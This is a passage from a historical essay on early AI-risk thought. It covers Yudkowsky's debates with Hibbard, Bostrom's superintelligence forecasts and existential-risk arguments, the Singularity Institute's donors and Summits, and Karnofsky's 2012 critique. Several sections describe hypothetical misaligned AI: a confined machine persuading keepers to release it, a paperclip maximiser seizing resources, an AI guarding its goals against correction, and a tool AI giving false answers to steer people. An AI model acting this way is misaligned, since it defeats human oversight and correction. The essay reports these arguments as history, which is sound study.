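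The hope that a few people could win the race is hard to reconcile with this argument about computing power. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because their owners might create an AI by brute force without understanding it. Those owners would be rich organisations, and his own group would have to solve a harder problem before those organisations solved an easier one. Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers, and in 2005 he named Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense among the institute's competitors. He thought the government would take over the institute's project even if it won the race. In 1977, officials had silenced George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin's Milwaukee campus, when he tried to patent an encryption device.

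A small group can also matter by persuading larger ones, which was the purpose of the 2001 guidelines. This doesn't require a fast takeoff or winning the race, and a slow takeoff would give the group more time to persuade people.

### Politics or theory

*Creating Friendly AI* opposed both regulation and Joy's proposal of relinquishment. Yudkowsky expected any rules Congress passed to be "completely unworkable", and he thought the most advanced projects would have the best researchers, who were the most likely to get Friendliness right. Hibbard considered this naive. He expected companies to give their AIs the goal of making profits and governments to want political and military power, and he thought only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone else.

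Yudkowsky answered that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that few people want to destroy the world, so the danger was that somebody would do it by accident. Building an AI without knowing how to give it the intended goals would be suicide, whatever those goals were, and anyone who did know how could also give it fair ones. Rivals who believe the warning about suicide have a good reason to cooperate, but an organisation that learned how to control an AI's goals could still choose selfish ones. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who understood the art so well would use it for something "so small and mean". He had given up a similar assumption about machines, that enough understanding brings good intentions.

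The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had praised Yudkowsky's book, thought the dispute depended on takeoff speed. Regulation and careful peer review were relevant if true AI arrived gradually, he thought, and much of what the institute said was more relevant if it didn't. He guessed that there would be a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find reassuring. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, agreed that timing was crucial. He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, during which frightened voters would demand action. He thought it would take that long because difficult technical problems would remain and even a very intelligent machine would need long experience to develop good judgement.

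Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe singularity, and said that every previous advocate of regulation had failed to do so. Hibbard replied that he was arguing from the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation. This reply didn't specify what the law should contain, though he drafted one when the institute asked. He also thought regulation would be counterproductive while AI was still so primitive, so in 2003 neither man wanted the government to restrict AI research yet. Hibbard wanted to build a public movement that could demand safe AI later, while Yudkowsky was looking for an executive director and some very good programmers.

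## Nick Bostrom recasts the singularity as existential risk, 1998 to 2005

While Eliezer Yudkowsky was working on Friendly AI, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom brought many of the same ideas into academic philosophy. He had joined the Extropians list in the 1990s and commented on Vinge's claim in 1998. By 2003 he had turned superintelligence into a question that moral philosophers could debate without believing in a singularity, and by 2005 he had an institute at Oxford where he could study it.

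In 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce, a British philosopher who wanted to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, founded the World Transhumanist Association. The extropians were mostly libertarian, and Bostrom and Pearce wanted an organisation for transhumanists of every political persuasion. They also wanted academics to take transhumanism seriously. The association started the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which published Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1999 Bostrom and others wrote *The Transhumanist FAQ* to introduce the movement's ideas. The journal later took the more neutral name *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, under which it published Bostrom's paper on existential risk.

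### How long before superintelligence?

Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* is still a forecast in the style of Moravec and Kurzweil. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in almost every field, including scientific work, wisdom and social skills. It need not be conscious and could be a computer, a network or living tissue. A company doesn't qualify, because it isn't a single intellect and does many things worse than one person can.

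He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying the number of neurons, the connections per neuron, the signals per second and the bits per signal:

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 operations a second and treated it as roughly an upper limit, since the brain seems to do much of its work redundantly. Moravec's figure of 10^14 was his lower limit. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12, which gave these dates:

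| Operations a second | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 | 2015 | 2024 |

AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years to use such machines.

For the software, Bostrom proposed copying how the brain learns. He thought the brain probably used only a few learning rules and that the cortex organised itself largely through experience. When researchers rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough by 2012 to make this possible. He was right that machines could learn most of what they need from data. But he thought backpropagation, a standard way to train artificial neural networks, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, and developers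 now use it to train far larger networks.

Bostrom expected that once AI reached human level, AIs would help build better AIs, and he did not ask whether each improvement might be harder than the last. He wrote only a few sentences about the danger. He called the question of whether programmers could guarantee that a superintelligence would never harm people "a contentious topic", and he expected somebody to build one with or without such a guarantee.

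Bostrom later added four postscripts. In October 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, which meant that hardware had passed Moravec's figure on schedule. He saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, however. In March 2008 he explained that he had only set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put its probability below 50%.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

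The danger became Bostrom's main subject in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Car theft is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

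Bostrom argued that such risks need separate treatment because people have learned to handle plagues, wars and accidents by living through many of them. Nobody gets to learn from an extinction. He divided existential disasters into four classes:

| Class | What happens | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | Nanotechnological weapons |
| Crunch | People survive but can never become posthuman | Exhausted resources |
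| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but realises very little of what was possible and desirable | A flawed superintelligence takes over |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything we value | Evolution favours efficient minds that never play |

Bostrom tentatively ranked badly programmed superintelligence as the fourth most likely bang, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we live. Engineered germs came fifth. In his example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He referred readers to a draft of Yudkowsky's book on Friendly AI for further analysis, and he thanked Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's co-founder, for comments.

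The definition includes a transhumanist judgement about humanity's potential, though it looks neutral. If people lived comfortably for a million years but technical obstacles kept them from ever becoming posthuman, Bostrom would call that an existential disaster. Yet some transhumanists found his attitude too timid. In an essay for the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, the sociologist Steve Fuller complained that Bostrom "treats risk as a threat rather than as an opportunity".

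Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He called this a subjective opinion and did not calculate it. He added that even a 1% chance would deserve very serious attention, so readers could reject his estimate and still accept that the risk deserved attention. He proposed "Maxipok" as a rule of thumb for moral action, which means maximising the probability of an okay outcome, defined as any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

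Bostrom was willing to go further than Joy to enforce limits on nanotechnology. If a country refused controls on machines that could build a replicator capable of destroying the biosphere, he thought other countries might have to use force against it. He proposed nothing comparable for AI, because he wanted superintelligence to come early.

### Paperclips and first goals

In 1998 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that turns the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to see why anyone would build one. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he replaced the benches with paperclips and suggested that well-meaning programmers could build such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goals. Its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

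Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence's initial goals would be decisive because it would probably be too powerful for anyone to stop. It would plan better than its opponents and invent technologies they lacked. Even a machine confined to exchanging text with its keepers might persuade them to release it. He cited Yudkowsky's role-playing trials as "preliminary experimental evidence", although by the end of 2002 they consisted of only two private conversations.

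The machine would also keep its goals, for the reason Yudkowsky had given in 2001. If it stopped pursuing paperclips, there would be fewer paperclips. Bostrom found this reassuring as well, because a friendly machine would stay friendly for the same reason.

This argument applies to a machine with one clearly identified top goal. Bostrom noted that people may not have such a goal, and he recommended giving a superintelligence one so that it would stay friendly. But the same design would also preserve a mistake in the goal, which is why Yudkowsky had looked for goals that could be corrected. Bostrom suggested asking the superintelligence how we would judge an outcome if we had better minds and had thought about it for a very long time, and Yudkowsky developed a similar idea the following year. Such proposals help only if the machine is already motivated to act on the answer.

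The claim that the first machine would have no rivals depends largely on a fast takeoff, as it did for Yudkowsky. Bostrom thought going from human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years", and he used the phrase "singularity hypothesis" only for that possibility. He had dropped the curve of accelerating progress and the idea that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable, but he still relied on something like Good's intelligence explosion.

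He nevertheless advised people to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to protect them from a superintelligence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of extinction and superintelligence a 20% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both, and the total risk is

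1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%

If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the total risk is 20%. But this assumes that waiting wouldn't make superintelligence safer. If researchers could use the extra years to cut its risk from 20% to below about 11%, waiting would be better.

### The arithmetic of astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. He took an estimate that advanced computers could extract 10^42 operations a second from each star, and assumed that simulating a human mind takes 10^17. The number of people who could live at once is then

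10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

If each life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 lives, or by Bostrom's rounding about 10^29 a second. Even without simulated people, he put the loss at more than ten trillion lives a second, assuming ten billion biological humans could live around each star.

These numbers seem to call for the fastest possible progress. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay would lose only a small part of it. He wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He gave no derivation, but it is short. Let L be the length of the future in years, with every year equally valuable, and let p be the chance of reaching it. A delay of d years is just worth a one-point gain in p when

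(p + 0.01) × (L − d) = p × L

d = 0.01 × L / (p + 0.01)

Since no probability can exceed 1, d is at least a hundredth of L. Galaxies last for billions of years, so L is at least a billion and d at least 10 million.

Yudkowsky's argument for hurrying counted only people alive in 2000. By that count, delaying the singularity by a year was worth the resulting deaths only if it cut the risk of extinction by nearly one percentage point. Bostrom also counted future people, so if the future lasts a billion years, a cut of one part in a billion is enough to justify the same delay.

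The 10-million-year figure assumes that humanity will be safe once it has spread through space. If a 0.1% risk of extinction remained in every century, humanity could expect to last about 100,000 years, and lowering the earlier risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of only about 1,000 years. That is still far longer than the delays of years or decades that Bostrom thought realistic. But the calculation gives only the value of reducing the risk, not a way to reduce it.

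The main objection is that the argument counts people who may never exist. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and never being born harms nobody. Bostrom accepted that extinction would look less exceptional on this view. It would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a disaster he placed "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease.

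Bostrom replied that some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, if a singularity or a cure for ageing came in time. Technological forecasts had been so unreliable that he thought nobody should put the probability of this below about 1%. A 1% chance of a billion years of life is worth 10 million years in expectation, if later years are worth as much as earlier ones. Forecasters' poor record is a good reason to avoid extreme confidence, but it doesn't establish 1% in particular.

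This reply makes avoiding extinction enormously important again, but safety no longer takes priority over speed. As Bostrom himself said, people who die before the technology arrives gain nothing from it, so anyone who holds the person-affecting view must weigh the danger of haste against the deaths that delay would cause.

Later writers have mostly drawn on the part of the paper about extinction. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that they usually use the phrase for the loss from never settling space, whereas Bostrom's title refers to the loss from settling it late.

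### A singularity without a date

Bostrom used the figure of 10^17 operations a second in 1998 to estimate when superintelligence might arrive, and again in 2003 to estimate how many people the future could hold. A thousandfold error in the figure would not have changed his 2003 conclusion. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he repeated the hardware forecast but wrote that "the exact numbers don't matter much here", because computers would almost certainly match the brain's power well before 2050.

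Bostrom also used the word "singularity" less. In *Existential Risks* it appears only in the titles of works he cites, and in *Astronomical Waste* he puts it in quotation marks. To answer him, sceptics now had to argue that the chance of superintelligence was negligible, that nobody could make it safer, or that future people don't count, instead of finding fault with Kurzweil's curve. But an argument without a date is harder to test and gives little guidance on how urgently to act. On the person-affecting view, the date still matters a great deal, because it determines who lives to benefit.

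### An institute at Oxford

Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford when he met James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur turned futurist and philanthropist. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom heard from the philosopher Julian Savulescu that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and made his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, Oxford also seated Bostrom and Martin together at a dinner for donors. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, its largest gift until then, and a small part of it funded the Future of Humanity Institute for three years.

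Bostrom hired three researchers, including Anders Sandberg, another veteran of the Extropians list. At first they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024) recalled in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that money was short and that staff sometimes had to research less relevant topics to pay the bills. Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, but AI was one subject among several. AI became a major focus only around 2010, after a chapter of a book Bostrom was writing had begun to grow into *Superintelligence* (2014). Direct funding from Martin's school ended in 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, and other donors took over.

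In 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute, stopped it from hiring and raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds". Staff had once counted 308 emails needed to get one small grant into their account.

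Some insiders also blamed the institute. Ough quotes a former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as writing that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 in a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Most of what is known about the quarrel comes from the institute's own people, because the faculty's chair declined to be interviewed and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with the same vague statement it had issued when the institute closed.

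## Donors and Singularity Summits, 2005 to 2012

James Martin's gift paid for Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, but the Singularity Institute had no endowment or university support. It needed a three-month appeal to raise $35,000 in 2004, but by 2012 it was receiving about a million dollars a year in donations. A few people who had made money in technology gave much of what it raised in between, and the institute looked for more supporters through an annual conference and blogs about clear thinking.

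### Who paid

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, became the institute's most important backer. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 he matched donations up to a total of $100,000, according to Timelines, and he joined the board of advisers that February.

The best guide to the following years is *SIAI* (Reinhart, 2011), a post in which a prospective donor reviewed the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the filings under the institute's later name, provides full totals from 2010.

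| Year | Total income | Known sources and events |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | at least $133,000 | Thiel's matching offer opens in December |
| 2006 | – | Thiel's offer closes in February; donations rise noticeably |
| 2007 | at least $323,000 | Thiel gives $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000 |
| 2008 | – | The institute runs a deficit and spends part of its 2007 surplus |
| 2009 | – | The institute reports a theft of $118,803 |
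| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 from donations, $158,891 from programmes |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 from donations, $282,134 from programmes |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 from donations, $295,086 from programmes, $332,324 from selling assets |

The figure for 2005 is inferred. The institute started the year with about $32,450 and, judging by its accounts, finished with $165,284, so it must have taken in at least the difference. "Programmes" means mainly the Singularity Summit, and the 2012 asset sales probably include the sale of the Summit that December.

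In February 2011 the institute told GiveWell (2011), an organisation that evaluates charities, that it had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year. Thiel gave $250,000 of this, or between 36% and 50%, which would have covered about half of the institute's annual expenses of around $500,000. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The institute spent another $15,000 a month on a programme for visiting fellows, most of whom received only room and board.

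Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped develop Skype, appears in the records later. For a month from 21 December 2010, he and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans matched donations up to $125,000. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists lifetime totals of $1,627,000 for Thiel's foundation and $1,631,447 for Tallinn. Tallinn's total includes later gifts and matching funds, so these figures are poor evidence of who gave more before 2013. Thiel's dated gifts add up to $475,000. If his foundation's total includes them, his other gifts came to more than $1.1 million.

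Reinhart had expected to find many small donations and wrote that he "must have been out to lunch". Small donors existed, but they were hard to reach. Louie Helm, who raised money for the institute, complained in a comment on Reinhart's post that its Facebook appeal was stuck at $9,606.01, behind a charity for Romanian animals. That December a supporter posted an appeal titled *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011).

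The institute was also fragile. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had been stealing from it, and within months she became its chief operating officer. The loss equaled about 18% of the institute's 2010 spending. According to a comment on Reinhart's post, the board then began reviewing bank transactions every month, and by 2011 three of its five members were major recent donors.

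### Why they gave

Thiel backed the institute as one of several radical technology projects. In late 2010 he invited wealthy people in Silicon Valley to a "Breakthrough Philanthropy" event for eight groups, which worked on nanotechnology, life extension, floating cities and other projects. According to Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser*, Thiel would match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per group. About 200 people came, so his match could have reached $1.6 million.

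Thiel himself emphasised speed that autumn when he announced grants for people under 20 who left education to pursue their ideas. He praised ideas that "couldn't wait until graduation", according to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*. A speaker's biography at SMU, a university in Dallas, says he funds the institute's "artificial intelligence research" and doesn't mention danger. He also gave more to other causes. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview recorded between sessions of a Summit, reports that in 2006 he pledged $3.5 million in matching funds to research against ageing. That is more than twice his foundation's lifetime total for the institute.

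Thiel may still have cared about the risk, but a donor could support the institute because he wanted advanced AI to arrive, so a donation is not necessarily evidence of fear.

Reinhart gave a different reason. He was worried about existential risk and had promised to pay for one person to attend the institute's short course in rationality. The cost was small, and he thought the course might produce someone who would solve an important problem. After studying the filings, he decided to give more than he had promised, and his lifetime total reached $50,050. He was also a member of Alcor, which freezes people after death, so the old extropian interests persisted. Tallinn has said in later interviews that reading Yudkowsky's essays made him take the danger seriously.

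### The case put to donors

In 2010 the institute set out its argument in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Yudkowsky and colleagues distanced themselves from forecasts like Kurzweil's. They didn't claim to know when an intelligence explosion would happen, and they suspected that AI needed new ideas in software more than faster chips.

The paper describes the danger posed by Bostrom's paperclip maker, a machine that bears no malice toward people but has other uses for the resources they need. The paper adds that the machine's goal need not be as odd as making paperclips, because many different goals would lead a machine to gather resources.

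The paper is more careful than Good about speed. It describes two opposing effects, that each improvement helps an AI find further improvements but the easiest ones come first. Yudkowsky and colleagues expect the first effect to be stronger, for two reasons. First, if AI is limited mainly by software, there may be a lot of cheap hardware available when somebody writes the right program, and its owners could run many fast copies at once. Second, humans are probably a poor guide to the limits of intelligence, since we are only the first, and "possibly dumbest", species able to build a technological civilisation.

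Both reasons support a large jump, but they don't show that progress would keep accelerating. Spare hardware runs out once the copies fill it, which is close to Hanson's point in 1998 that a single gain in speed raises output without raising the growth rate. And even if machines could become far more intelligent than humans, each improvement might be hard to make.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues, like Vinge, thought competition would make restrictions on AI hard to enforce, so they preferred to make sure that the machine had the right goals. Engineers can check that Deep Blue searches for winning positions even though they can't prove that it will win, and the institute hoped for the same kind of guarantee about an AI's goals.

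The guarantee would have to be very strong, because the AI might make a million changes to its own code. Suppose each change has an independent chance p of corrupting its goals. The chance that the goals survive all of them is

(1 − p)^1,000,000

That comes to only 37% if p is one in a million, but 99% if p is one in a hundred million. The calculation does not appear in the paper, but it illustrates why the institute wanted mathematical proofs and did not trust ordinary testing.

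An AI would at least try to protect its goals, as Bostrom had argued in 2003. The paper compares such an AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. But goals that never change are also dangerous, since a machine built to enforce the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The Deep Blue comparison is less apt today, because programmers wrote Deep Blue's goal into its code, whereas developers now train AI systems on data and can't simply read off the systems' goals.

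For donors, the important claim was about timing. The institute argued that because nobody knew how to build human-level AI, the most useful projects were those "whose benefits will compound over time", such as theories of stable goals, models of how AI might grow, and studies of how to avoid an arms race. It admitted that it was too small to do all this and offered to start the work for others to continue. This is a sensible case for giving early, but the paper gives no estimate of how much a given sum would reduce the risk. A reader who accepted every premise could still doubt that the institute was the right group to fund.

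### Seven Summits

The institute started the Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and Thiel in 2006 and ran it for seven years.

| Date | Place | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford University | A single day of talks |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | Cost the institute $101,577 |
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | Subtitled "Opportunity, Risk, Leadership" |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | Larger than in 2008 |
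| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | First Summit to make a surplus |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | More than 900 people attended |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | The last one the institute ran |

Speakers at the summits included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the mathematician Stephen Wolfram, the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey, and Hanson and Sandberg from the old Extropians list. Kurzweil, Thiel and the economist Tyler Cowen spoke in 2011.

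Tickets to the 2007 Summit probably cost $50. Reinhart believed that the Summits were free until 2008, but *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) gives the $50 price. Emerson is more likely to be right, because he was then the institute's director and was selling the tickets, and the filings record the first income from programmes that year. He kept the price low to attract a large audience, though the institute would have needed to sell more than 2,000 tickets at $50 to cover the costs. By 2011 the institute's programmes brought in roughly $310 for each person at the Summit, counting sponsorship, but the institute told GiveWell that the Summit was only slightly profitable, so the event's main value was publicity.

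Clearly fewer talks were about danger than about promise, though the exact ratio is difficult to give. In *The Singularity Wars*, a short history by a supporter, Fox (2013) wrote that the Summit was "always off-topic" for the institute. Speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them. The institute's own people sometimes discussed the intelligence explosion, but they also often moved on to rationality or scientific method.

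At the 2009 summit, for example, Salamon spoke about shaping an intelligence explosion and calculated the value of finding out which problems matter. Yudkowsky spoke about the mistakes people make when they think about giant risks. But Ben Goertzel, the institute's own director of research, described a route to beneficial AI through virtual pets and robot children.

Well-known speakers made the institute look serious even if they didn't share its views, and Reinhart argued that exposure to strange ideas would make experts less afraid of being ridiculed for working on AI risk. But one supporter told Fox that giving stage time to people who disagreed with the institute had been "bizarre." Somebody who came for Kurzweil could also easily go home more excited about AI without being more worried about it.

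### Another Singularity down the road

Kurzweil was listed on the institute's board from about 2007 to 2010, but he probably wasn't one of its leaders. In the comments on Fox's history, someone who had read the minutes reported that Kurzweil and Emerson had misunderstood each other, and that Kurzweil didn't know he was a member for most of this period. Another commenter said he attended at most one meeting. These are second-hand recollections, but neither commenter had an obvious reason to play down a famous person's involvement.

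Kurzweil put more of his energy into Singularity University, which he founded with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis in 2008. It taught entrepreneurs and executives about new technologies and encouraged them to use these to help humanity. Yudkowsky called this "technoyay". The university's students wanted to start companies or keep up with change, whereas the institute wanted a few people who could do mathematics and would worry about superintelligence.

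Fox thought its courses had little to do with the singularity, even in Kurzweil's sense, because they covered the next generation of products and not the transformation Kurzweil expected in the 2040s. A commenter replied that Kurzweil's singularity results from accelerating change, so the word could reasonably describe helping people take part in that change. Outsiders confused the two organisations for years. Thiel's evening in 2010 raised money for both.

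### Readers who became donors and staff

The institute's other supporters came from two blogs that mostly covered other topics. In April 2003, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that he planned a book about rationality to attract talented people. Hanson started *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about errors in reasoning, in November 2006, and Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. In February 2009, Yudkowsky set up a community site, *LessWrong*. By that April he had finished the "Sequences", a long series of posts covering topics from probability theory to the dangers of AI.

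According to a commenter on Fox's history, writing directly about future technology had not produced enough people who could think about it sensibly, so Yudkowsky first gathered readers who cared about good reasoning and then returned to AI. Fox had found the institute's website by chance in 2005 and assumed that others would do the same. He called the work on rationality a distraction from AI, but in the discussion he conceded that it had been much better at bringing in good people.

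Many of the visiting fellows had first encountered the institute's ideas on *LessWrong*. Luke Muehlhauser, who posted there as lukeprog, arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. He later admitted that he had felt uneasy asking for donations in those first months, because he could see the institute from the inside and "it wasn't pretty". Yudkowsky began publishing a serial novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in February 2010. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first discovered the institute through the novel.

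The donor list shows how often the same people read about the singularity, gave money and did the work. Rolf Nelson, who helped write the 2010 paper, has given $21,810, and Henrik Jonsson, who co-wrote a paper on machine ethics for the institute in 2009, has given $54,524. Peter McCluskey, who told the Extropians list in 1996 that the singularity was making him complacent, has given $34,100. These are lifetime totals and include gifts made after 2012.

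Recruiting in this way worked well as fundraising, but readers' agreement was less independent as evidence than it looked, because they had learned how to weigh arguments from the person whose argument they were judging. The problem extended to outsiders. When GiveWell's followers asked about the institute, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) explained that its author knew the subject only from the two blogs and from talking to Vassar.

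### Warning about AI and building it

The Singularity Institute had never given up the idea of building AI. Its *Research Areas* (2011) lists system design and implementation as part of the programme, mostly for a second phase. Goertzel, who became research director in 2007, wanted to start sooner. In July 2008, with the institute's support, he launched OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build general AI. A Google programme paid for 11 interns to work on it that summer.

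The same research page lists Shane Legg among those who had done important work on the mathematical theory of general intelligence. By then Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind, a company they started in London in 2010 to build general AI. Legg and Hassabis spoke at that year's Summit. They were looking for money and knew Thiel supported the event. The founders later said they met him at a gathering at his house, where Hassabis caught his interest by talking about chess. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors.

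A conference run by people who feared careless AI development had therefore helped one of the most ambitious AI companies find its first backers. Legg shared their concern, and in 2011 he told *LessWrong* readers that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century.

Other ties were looser. Moshe Looks, a Google researcher interested in general AI, had once appeared on the institute's blog as a scientific adviser, according to a comment on Reinhart's post. In the spring of 2011 Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, discussed the institute's work, and Dario Amodei joined their first phone call. Ten years later Amodei helped found Anthropic, which builds AI and campaigns for AI safety.

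These people could reach opposite decisions from one belief. If superhuman AI is possible and the first one may settle humanity's future, a person can conclude that everyone should be warned, or that somebody careful had better get there first. Another comment on Reinhart's post put numbers on the second conclusion. The writer thought the institute's own AI would turn out unfriendly with a probability of 80%, and anyone else's with a probability above 99%. He gave the institute a 10% chance of finishing first. Taking 1% as the chance that a rival's AI would be friendly, the overall chance of a good outcome with the institute in the race is

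0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 2.9%

Without the institute, humanity's chances are 1%. On these figures, the institute would nearly triple them by joining the race, even though its own machine would probably be a disaster.

The result depends on the gap between 20% and 1%, which is only the writer's opinion of the institute and its rivals. DeepMind's founders, or anyone after them, could do the same calculation with themselves as the careful group. The calculation also leaves out the effect of another competitor making everyone hurry. Persuading other builders might work better than competing with them. If warnings raised the chance that they would get it right from 1% to 3%, humanity's chances would be slightly better than with the institute in the race.

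Other readers of the post disliked the plan itself. One was more afraid of a secret project that succeeded in putting its own machine permanently in charge of the universe than of an ordinary AI built with reasonable care. Another cited the 2009 theft and warned that stealing code is not much harder than stealing money from a bank account. He wrote that anyone who took the risk seriously should demand the security that laboratories use for the most dangerous germs.

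## The argument outlives the word, 2012 to 2026

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell explained in a post on *LessWrong* why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. By January 2013 the institute had sold its conference and its name. Its staff still believed in an intelligence explosion, but they had begun telling critics that AI would be dangerous even without one.

### Karnofsky's objections

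Karnofsky's first objection was that a Friendly AI would itself be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the institute switched one on, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that its goals were safe. The argument might contain a mistake, or the machine might have a flawed picture of the world. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, which rested mainly on his view that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

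His second objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and it has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky thought a general AI could work the same way, calculating the best action and reporting it instead of carrying it out. People could use such a machine to test ideas about goals safely. He argued that the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design by assuming that AI would be an agent.

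Karnofsky's third objection concerned runaway self-improvement. He thought the institute's theory mattered only if there was a "discrete jump" to general AI. Otherwise, specialised programs would first change the world so much that theories from 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. He also expected this kind of self-improvement to come with or after powerful general AI, so it would not be how people got there.

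Karnofsky doubted the organisation as well. It had few impressive endorsements, and he suspected that its two most famous supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to rely on transparency and strong institutions. The staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but Karnofsky saw no evidence of it. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, and noted that Yudkowsky rejected it too. He still considered reducing existential risk a promising cause for donors.

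Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, read a draft and largely accepted the criticism of past management. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he took over. Most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice.

Yudkowsky answered the second objection in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that a tool stops sounding safe once somebody has to specify mathematically what it should tell the user. If programmers reward it for accurate predictions, it may choose predictions that come true because people believe them. If they reward it for good outcomes, it may say false things that lead people to produce those outcomes. Users also couldn't check many of its answers, such as a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer. A lot of software already acts without asking, including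 programs that trade shares within microseconds.

A system administrator commented on Karnofsky's post that whenever one of his programs answered questions reliably, he gave it the power to act with as little human input as possible. AI companies later did much the same with chatbots, which at first only answered questions and now also run code and use other software. Karnofsky was right that a very capable general system could start out as a tool, but the distinction between tools and agents offered little lasting protection, because users get more work out of an agent.

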